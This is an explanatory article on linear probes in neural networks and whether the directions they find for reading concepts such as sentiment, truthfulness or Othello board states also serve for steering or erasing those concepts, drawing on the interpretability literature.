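# Can a linear probe that detects a concept be used to steer or remove it?

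## Probes, steering and concept removal

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a movie review is positive, from the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a text. Training the probe produces a vector with one weight for each of those numbers. Researchers often add this vector to the network's internal state to push the output toward the concept, which is called steering. They also use it for concept removal, or erasure, in which they delete the part of the internal state that lies along the vector so that a classifier can no longer predict the concept from what remains. Neither operation requires retraining the network. But a vector that predicts a concept well may work poorly for steering or removal, because these change the network's computation rather than just measure it.

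### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at a given layer. In current models it usually has several thousand coordinates.

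Attention modules and MLPs do not replace the vector they receive. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

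Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A researcher can add a vector to this sum just as an attention module does, and every later layer receives the total.

Adding a vector for "positive sentiment" to a model's activations only makes sense if something in the model corresponds to it. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe as the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under the hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with that direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction changes the model's behavior accordingly. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Evidence that a direction measures a concept is much easier to collect than evidence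 that adding it changes behavior as predicted.

### Training and scoring a probe

Sentiment in movie reviews will serve as the example. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) uses short reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated), so every review has a sentiment label. The template also provides a behavior to observe, because a model that detects the sentiment should continue a positive review with a word like "great" and a negative one with a word like "terrible".

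To train a probe, one runs the model on many such reviews, records the activation h at the adjective, and fits a classifier to the recorded vectors. The model itself stays fixed. The standard choice of classifier is logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a review is positive as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h is the dot product of the weights with the activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and w·h is the activation's score.

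A simpler way to get a direction, without iterative fitting, is to subtract the average activation of the negative reviews from that of the positive reviews. The result, called the mean difference, points from the center of the negative group to the center of the positive group. It ignores how the activations spread within each group, which logistic regression can take into account. The mean difference can also be used as a probe by taking its dot product with new activations.

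A probe should be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. Tigges and colleagues held out some of the adjectives and the activations at the verbs for this purpose. If the probe predicts the labels of held-out examples better than chance, the concept is decodable from the layer the probe was trained on. Accuracy depends on the threshold chosen to separate positive from negative scores, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three positive reviews score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two negative reviews score 0.5 and −1.0. The positive review scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

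### Three ways to change an activation

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v can be the probe direction or the mean difference, and α sets the strength. To turn a review negative, one uses a negative α. Tigges and colleagues gave the model an opening in which the writer says they loved the movie, added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction at an early layer, and let the model complete the text.

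Papers measure steering strength differently. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making a model's answers more truthful, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measure it in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, and apply the shift again at every new token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) scale it by the length of the activation vector.

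Li and colleagues also point out that shifting h along the probe's weights amounts to one step of gradient ascent on the probe's output. This is because the gradient of log p with respect to h is (1 − p)w, a multiple of w. Adding αw, with α positive, therefore raises the probe's score by exactly α‖w‖² at the point where it is added. This holds for any model, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then writes a more positive review.

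Removal, in its simplest form, subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the probe direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This projection sets the score of every activation to zero, so that probe can no longer distinguish a positive review from a negative one. A variant sets the score to its average over some dataset, since a score of zero may not be neutral. A newly trained probe might still detect sentiment along another direction, which is the problem that formal erasure methods address.

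The remaining operation is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of the activation from one input with the same part from another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether some location in the network holds the sum of the first two, one runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but overwrites that location with the value it takes for 4, 5, 6. If it does hold that sum, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, calls the input being processed the base and the one that supplies the replacement the source.

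In a language model, the quantity of interest rarely has its own neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore extends the swap to subspaces of an activation, which can be as small as a single direction. For sentiment, the base can be a positive review and the source a negative one of the same length. The intervention swaps only their scores along the sentiment direction and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged.

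A made-up example with two-dimensional activations shows how the operations compare. Let the probe direction be w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A positive review has activation h = (2, 1) and a score of 2, and a negative review has activation n = (1, −2) and a score of −1.

| Edit to the positive review | Formula | Activation afterwards | Score afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
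| Steering with α = −4 | h + αw | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| Projection | h − (w·h)w | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Interchange with the negative review | h + (w·n − w·h)w | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

All three edits move the activation along the same line and differ only in where it ends up. The interchange is the same as steering with α = −3, except that a real review sets the size of the shift. The activation's score therefore stays within the range that real inputs produce, whereas steering can create activations the model never encounters in normal use. Tigges and colleagues raise this concern about their own steering test.

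### Where the practice came from

Researchers were already training classifiers on word vectors in 2015, according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" and the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these probes to thermometers. They kept the probes' training signals from reaching the network so that they could measure it without interfering with it.

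In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate, say, images of striped things from random images. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They then used this vector as a direction of change, calculating how the network's output for "zebra" would respond to an infinitesimal movement of the activation along it.

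Soon after, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes to edit a language model's activations. The researchers trained the probes on a recurrent model, an older type, to predict whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. They paused the model just after the subject, shifted its activations slightly to reduce the probe's error, and let it continue. The shift used the correct label for each sentence, so the method was more a way to test the probe than to control a model.

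The current practice dates largely from 2023. Li and colleagues ranked a model's attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention module) by how well a probe on each one detected truthful answers, then shifted the activations of the best ones. They named two natural directions for the shift, the probe's weights and the line between the class means. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted "reading vectors" for concepts such as honesty, then added, subtracted or projected out the same vectors. Their default method uses no labels and finds the main axis of variation among differences between activations, so a reading vector is not always a trained probe, but they use it like one. They warned that "what is effective for reading representations may not necessarily enable controlling them".

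### From detecting to intervening

A researcher might train a sentiment probe, see a high AUROC, and then add the probe's weights to the residual stream to turn reviews negative. This reasoning depends on five premises, and each can be false even when all the earlier ones are true.

1. The concept is decodable. A linear probe predicts sentiment from the activations of held-out reviews. This fails if the layer carries no information about sentiment, or carries it in a form that no single weighted sum can recover.

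2. The score measures the concept and not a correlate. Imagine that most of the positive reviews in the dataset are about comedies. A probe that has learned to detect comedies will then do well on held-out reviews from the same dataset. Genre is here a nuisance: an attribute distinct from the concept but correlated with it in the data. Steering with such a probe might produce jokes instead of praise.

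3. The model uses the information. Belinkov traces the difficulty to the way probes come about: one trains the probe after the model, on stored activations, and the model's own task plays no part in it. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal case. A network receives three numbers i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, and there is no correlate to confuse it with, yet one can overwrite that unit with any value and the output will not move.

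4. The direction that reads the concept also writes it. Even where later layers depend on sentiment, they may respond to a different direction from the one that best separates the two groups of reviews.

5. The edit leaves other behavior alone. A vector that does make the review negative may also spoil its grammar or change what it says about the plot. There is a geometric reason to expect some of this. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, as many researchers suspect, the directions for those concepts cannot all be at right angles. Adding αw then changes the score along any other direction u by α(w·u), which is zero only when the two are perpendicular. Changes outside the target concept are side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measure them on neutral sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with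 and without the edit. A value of zero means that the predictions on those sentences have not changed at all.

Removal relies on much the same premises. The fourth premise becomes that deleting the component along w removes what the later layers respond to.

A high AUROC supports decodability. With carefully chosen test data, such as reviews in which genre and sentiment vary independently, it can also support the premise that the score measures the concept. It can't support the other three premises, because obtaining it doesn't involve changing anything in the model. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish correlation from three kinds of experiment that intervene on the model. In manipulation experiments, researchers stimulate or suppress the identified activity and compare the effect with a baseline. In termination experiments, they remove that activity and measure what the model loses.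 In recovery experiments, they remove the concept completely, put the identified activity back, and check how much performance returns.

These experiments are easier to interpret when they succeed. If adding the sentiment vector leaves the review as positive as before, the model may not use sentiment at that layer, it may respond to a different direction, or the shift may have been too small. A projection that changes nothing is just as ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy of the information elsewhere in the model can preserve the behavior.

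## What high probe accuracy shows, and what it leaves open

A high AUROC on held-out examples doesn't show whether the probe detects the concept or a correlate, or whether the model uses the information. Researchers can investigate the first question without intervening on the activations directly, by editing the input text and checking how the probe's score changes.

### Equally accurate scores can measure different things

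Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let T be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it. Let N, the nuisance variable, be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticizes it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the four kinds of review score as follows.

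| Review | T | N | s₁ | s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting a review to praise the food instead of criticizing it changes only s₂.

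When the data are correlated, the AUROC can stay high in much worse cases. Suppose food and service agree in 90% of the good-service reviews and 90% of the bad-service ones, and α = 2. The score then misranks a pair only when the good-service review has bad food (score 1) and the bad-service review has good food (score 2). This happens in a random pair with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the AUROC is 0.99, even though the score responds twice as strongly to food as to service. A score that measured only food would still have an AUROC of 0.90.

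Psychologists have the same problem with their tests. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems may partly measure reading ability. A test has construct validity if its scores measure what they are supposed to measure, and discriminant evidence is one part of showing this. Among people who are equally good at arithmetic, the arithmetic score shouldn't depend on how well they read. Reading and arithmetic scores may still be correlated overall, because the two abilities may well go together.

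Klein looked for discriminant evidence in real probes, using four pairs of target and nuisance. The pairs were service and food in restaurant reviews, occupation (surgeon or nurse) and gender in short biographies, and, in Amazon reviews, negative sentiment paired first with negation words such as "not" and then with first-person words such as "I". For each pair, Klein fitted 70 standard probes to each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, across seven layers and three fitting methods, including logistic regression and the mean difference. In the main experiment, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples.

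The test used texts edited so that only the nuisance changed. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model produced the others, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. A probe's nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score that these edits cause, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 0 means there is no net shift, and 1 means that flipping the nuisance moves the score as much as flipping the target would.

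The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes that were statistically equivalent in AUROC to the best one.

| Target / nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Their nuisance sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service / food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation / gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
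| | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment / negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment / first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

The scores of some "service" probes move most of the way to the other class when only the sentences about food change. Picking the most accurate probe doesn't reliably avoid this, since the rank correlation between AUROC and this nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that the probe responds to its target doesn't help either, because all the near-best restaurant probes responded close to fully to edits of the service, regardless of how much they responded to edits of the food.

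Most of the dependence comes from the probe's training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person words appear almost equally often in negative reviews (66%) and positive ones (68%), while negation is much more common in negative reviews. Yet when Klein resampled the training data so that each nuisance matched sentiment 90% of the time, the probes picked up first-person words at least as much as negation. When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in the training data, the net effect nearly disappeared for the biographies and the Amazon reviews.

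Some of the effect remained for the restaurant reviews. The directions for food and service in the models' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so a mean difference for service points partly toward food even when the data are balanced. Scores for individual reviews also moved more than the net shift shows. In Qwen, the median net shift was 0.07, but the median absolute shift was 0.25, because some scores rose and others fell.

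A researcher with labels for the nuisance can do better without any edited texts. Klein's most useful criterion was to choose the probe with the best AUROC on the mismatched examples alone, such as good service with bad food. On Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 for the biographies, and reduced average AUROC by at most 0.012 in any setting. Adding probes fitted after projecting out the nuisance direction to the candidates lowered the two sensitivities further, to 0.34 and 0.03.

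This evidence covers only nuisances that someone identified, and the two judges often disagreed about which edits were clean. Klein also never changes the models' activations, so the experiments don't show how the probes would work as steering vectors.

### When the nuisance is the next word

In a chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a less obvious confound is the word the model is about to write. Just before the model writes a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe that predicts the final answer from activations partway through the reasoning may therefore be detecting the upcoming word, though researchers have taken this kind of success as a sign that the model has already decided.

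In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes at the same positions to predict two different targets: the next candidate answer the model would mention and its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and used only the puzzles it went on to answer correctly. They took the activation just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided that it hadn't yet named the right one. Probes predicted the next candidate with 96.6% accuracy (baseline 23.4%), but the final answer with 22.1% accuracy (baseline 18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

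The probe could detect the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance (18.2%) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, and fell back to 38.9% two tokens after. A probe trained only at the position one token before the answer would look like an excellent detector of the model's decision.

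Other settings give the opposite result. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order. The method of fitting a second probe to the rival explanation at the same positions still applies.

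### The prompts behind a direction

A probe direction also depends on the prompts that produced its activations. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Researchers usually compute these directions as the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that look like ordinary use. Because an evaluation can be announced in many ways, Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text in all of them.

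When two directions were computed from separate halves of the tasks using the same pair of framings, their cosine similarity was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees, and only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. A direction can therefore look extremely stable under more data and still depend heavily on one choice of wording.

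The choice also changed whether the evaluation-awareness score appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which two published studies had disagreed. On four Qwen2.5 models, the score correlated positively with size for 21 of the 36 pairs and negatively for 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Four models are few for such estimates, and when Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the magnitudes changed, but both positive and negative correlations appeared again.

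The test data were themselves confounded by word choice. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained, and no activations, separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also scrambled the labels used to build one study's directions, so that the labels carried no information about evaluation. When scored in the same way, including picking the best layer, directions built from the scrambled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published values.

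Truth probes are sensitive to prompts too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements, such as one that places Paris in France, with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" Adding the question changes the geometry of the probes. The probes take their reading at the final punctuation mark, which differs between the two templates, but a control with matching punctuation gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. A probe's accuracy under one template therefore doesn't show whether its direction is the right one for steering under another.

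### How much of the work the probe does

A flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn almost any labeling of its inputs. We therefore need to know how much a probe's accuracy reflects the activations before asking the separate question of whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only do well by identifying the word and memorizing its tag.

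A linear probe trained on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, had 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was barely more accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorized a great deal.

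Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang see a probe's results as depending on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation.

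Two papers criticize this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, while in the control task it always has the same tag. This makes the control task unusually easy to memorize and not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. The paper tests a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, and this probe learned the random tags with 74.5% accuracy. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper indicated that it was the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that, because the tags are random, success on them must come from the probe alone.

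A control task works best when it targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will lead to success when patched into the model. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this control, by an average of about 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

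### Information the model doesn't need

A selective probe shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but that information may be useless for the model's task. To create a case where it was certainly useless, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used only training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present.

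Probes for tense were about as accurate when the network had been trained only on past-tense data as when it had been trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. For a network that adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.2% with past-tense data and 82.4% with unrestricted data, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for recurrent networks, and for probes that detected whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

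Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to roughly 61% to 64%, which is still above chance. Varying tense in training made no consistent difference. In another experiment, the networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, while the letter "c" appeared at random elsewhere in half of the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which was useless for the task.

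These networks are small and old, and the probes had a hidden layer. Large language models also differ because they predict text of every kind, and almost any property one might probe for, such as tense or sentiment, helps with some of it. The narrower lesson for these models is that they may use a property in some contexts, or at some layers, without using it for the behavior a researcher wants to change.

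Experiments on transformers also suggest that accurate probes don't always find directions that control behavior. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models of balanced bracket sequences, where each bracket has an exact nesting depth. Probes recover this depth even on sequences unlike the training data, but deleting the subspace they use has almost no effect on the models' behavior (though a redundant copy of the depth information elsewhere may be preserving it). The effect of editing can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that the relation between a concept and its parent category is linearly decodable in all four models tested. Editing along the corresponding directions had a relatively strong influence on word predictions in the two Llama models, but its influence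 was often weak in Qwen3 14B.

A model can also use only part of a probe's direction. In *Decodability Is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one aligns with the probe direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

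Tiwari and colleagues then deleted features to see how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. But the probe-only features changed the probe's own score more than the shared ones did. The gap in flipped answers was smaller when the experiment was repeated on five resamples of the data (10.5% against 5.9%). Some gap is also expected, since the shared features were selected partly for their influence on the answer. The more useful result is that most of the features the probe weights heavily have little effect on the answer. So if steering along a truth probe works, a small part of the vector may be responsible.

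### The Othello network

The best-known case of a probe finding something that a model uses comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The network was given only the names of squares, never the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on those games.

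Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the rate of about 27% for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

They then used the nonlinear probe to edit the board. For a chosen square, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state, and let the network continue. Later layers partly restored the original board from information the edit hadn't touched, so they repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onward. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against the edited board, the predictions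 averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no fixed direction separates black discs from white ones. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

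These linear directions also worked for editing. When flipping a disc, adding the right direction at every layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the gradient method did. When erasing a disc, it reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. But the network doesn't seem to rely on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler shortcuts for boards that are nearly full. Edits late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors.

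In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network.

Othello is close to an ideal case for turning a probe into an edit. The legal moves depend on the board and whose turn it is, so tracking the board is very useful to a network that has to predict them, whereas the earlier networks did not need tense for their task. The rules also determine which moves the model should predict after an edit, so it is easy to tell whether the edit worked. With truthfulness or sentiment, it is less clear whether the model needs the concept and what it should do after an edit. The failed linear probes also show that low accuracy may only mean that the researcher's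 categories differ from the model's.

### Where information is readable and where it matters

Even when a model uses a quantity, the places where a probe reads it best may not be the places where changing it has an effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. The model divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and predicts the count from an additional token called CLS. The images contained one to ten black shapes, which the model counted perfectly.

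Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token, and ran interchange interventions that replaced a token's whole activation. In one experiment, one image contained only a square, and the other contained the same square and a rectangle. They copied the square's activation from the two-object image into the run on the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the prediction from one to two, even though the square itself was identical in both images.

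| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping the token change the prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively attribute this to how attention moves information between tokens. In the middle layers, the CLS token is still receiving information from the object tokens, so changing an object token affects the result, while a change to CLS is diluted by the information that arrives later. By the final layers, this transfer is over. The object tokens now contain an accurate count, but that count no longer affects the output.

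The evidence is from one small model and 20 pairs of images. The two methods also don't test quite the same thing, since a swap transfers everything in a token, while the probe detects only linearly encoded information about the total count. The middle-layer object tokens may hold partial or nonlinear information about the count that attention can combine across tokens. Swaps in images with more objects are consistent with this, since they often moved the prediction toward the other image's count without reaching it. In one case with four objects, copying in the activations of up to three of them never brought the prediction to four.

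Probe accuracy would be a poor way to choose where to intervene in this model. Among the object tokens, probes are most accurate in the final layers, where swapping an entire token does not change the prediction.

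## Why the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best for changing it

Within a single activation, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for editing it, just as the best tokens and layers for reading and editing differed in Huang and Chang's counting model. Even when a model uses a concept at the layer where the probe reads it, the probe's weight vector may be the wrong vector to add.

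A good probe direction separates the concept from everything else that varies in the activations, while a good steering vector changes the concept without changing anything else. These vectors generally differ when the coordinates of the activations are correlated.

### How spread within a class tilts a probe

Let D be the mean difference between the two classes, and let S be the within-class covariance matrix. S contains the variance of each coordinate among examples of the same class, and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Assume for simplicity that it is the same for both classes. For a probe direction w, the gap between the two average scores is w·D, and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀSw. The best direction makes the gap large relative to the spread, so it maximizes

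(w·D)² / (wᵀSw)

Setting the gradient to zero shows that Sw must be a multiple of D, which gives

w ∝ S⁻¹D

This is the Fisher discriminant. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides D's component along each principal axis of S by the variance along that axis, so the probe gives little weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction for such classes.

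For example, suppose the first of two coordinates averages 1 in positive movie reviews and −1 in negative ones, while the second averages 0 in both, so D = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. We can think of the second coordinate as the intensity of the wording, which also raises the first coordinate. A high first coordinate might come from praise or from intense wording, and subtracting most of the second coordinate corrects for the wording. The formula gives w ∝ (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away from D.

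| Scoring direction | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along D: (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Along w: (1, −0.9) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.999 |

The second coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.5, yet it makes the probe almost perfect.

To make an average negative review positive, we can add D, which moves its activation from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the center of the positive class. To change the first coordinate by the same amount along w, we have to add (2, −1.8), which moves the activation to (1, −1.8). This also changes the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Among positive reviews with a first coordinate of 1, the second coordinate has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the edited activation is about four standard deviations from the average. The probe's score doesn't reveal this problem. It rises by 3.62,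 although the average scores of the two classes differ by only 2.

With real activations, S has several thousand rows and columns, and researchers usually have too few examples to invert it. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (S + λI)⁻¹D, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. If S can be inverted, a small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant. A very large λ gives the mean difference, whether or not S can be inverted. In the example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.45), which is 24 degrees from D and has an AUROC of 0.988. With λ = 10, the direction is within 5 degrees of D.

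### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced this problem before it came up with language models. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes and want to know which parts of the brain the signal comes from. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One electrode picks up a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, so x₁ = s + d. The other picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though the second electrode picks up none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

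Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, since it extracts the signal and cancels everything else. They contrast it with the pattern, a vector that shows how strongly each coordinate expresses the signal, which is (1, 0) for the two electrodes. To get a pattern from a probe with score s = w·h, one writes the centered activations as

h = a·s + remainder

and requires the remainder to be uncorrelated with the score. Only one vector a satisfies this:

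a = Σw / var(s)

where Σ is the total covariance of the activations, with both classes pooled. Each entry of a is the covariance of one coordinate with the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score.

For the discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference. If a share p of the examples is positive, pooling the classes gives Σ = S + p(1−p)DDᵀ. Multiplying this by w = S⁻¹D gives

Σw = D + p(1−p)(D·w)D

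and both terms are multiples of D. In the movie review example with equal classes, the total variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is still 0.9. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0), which points along D again.

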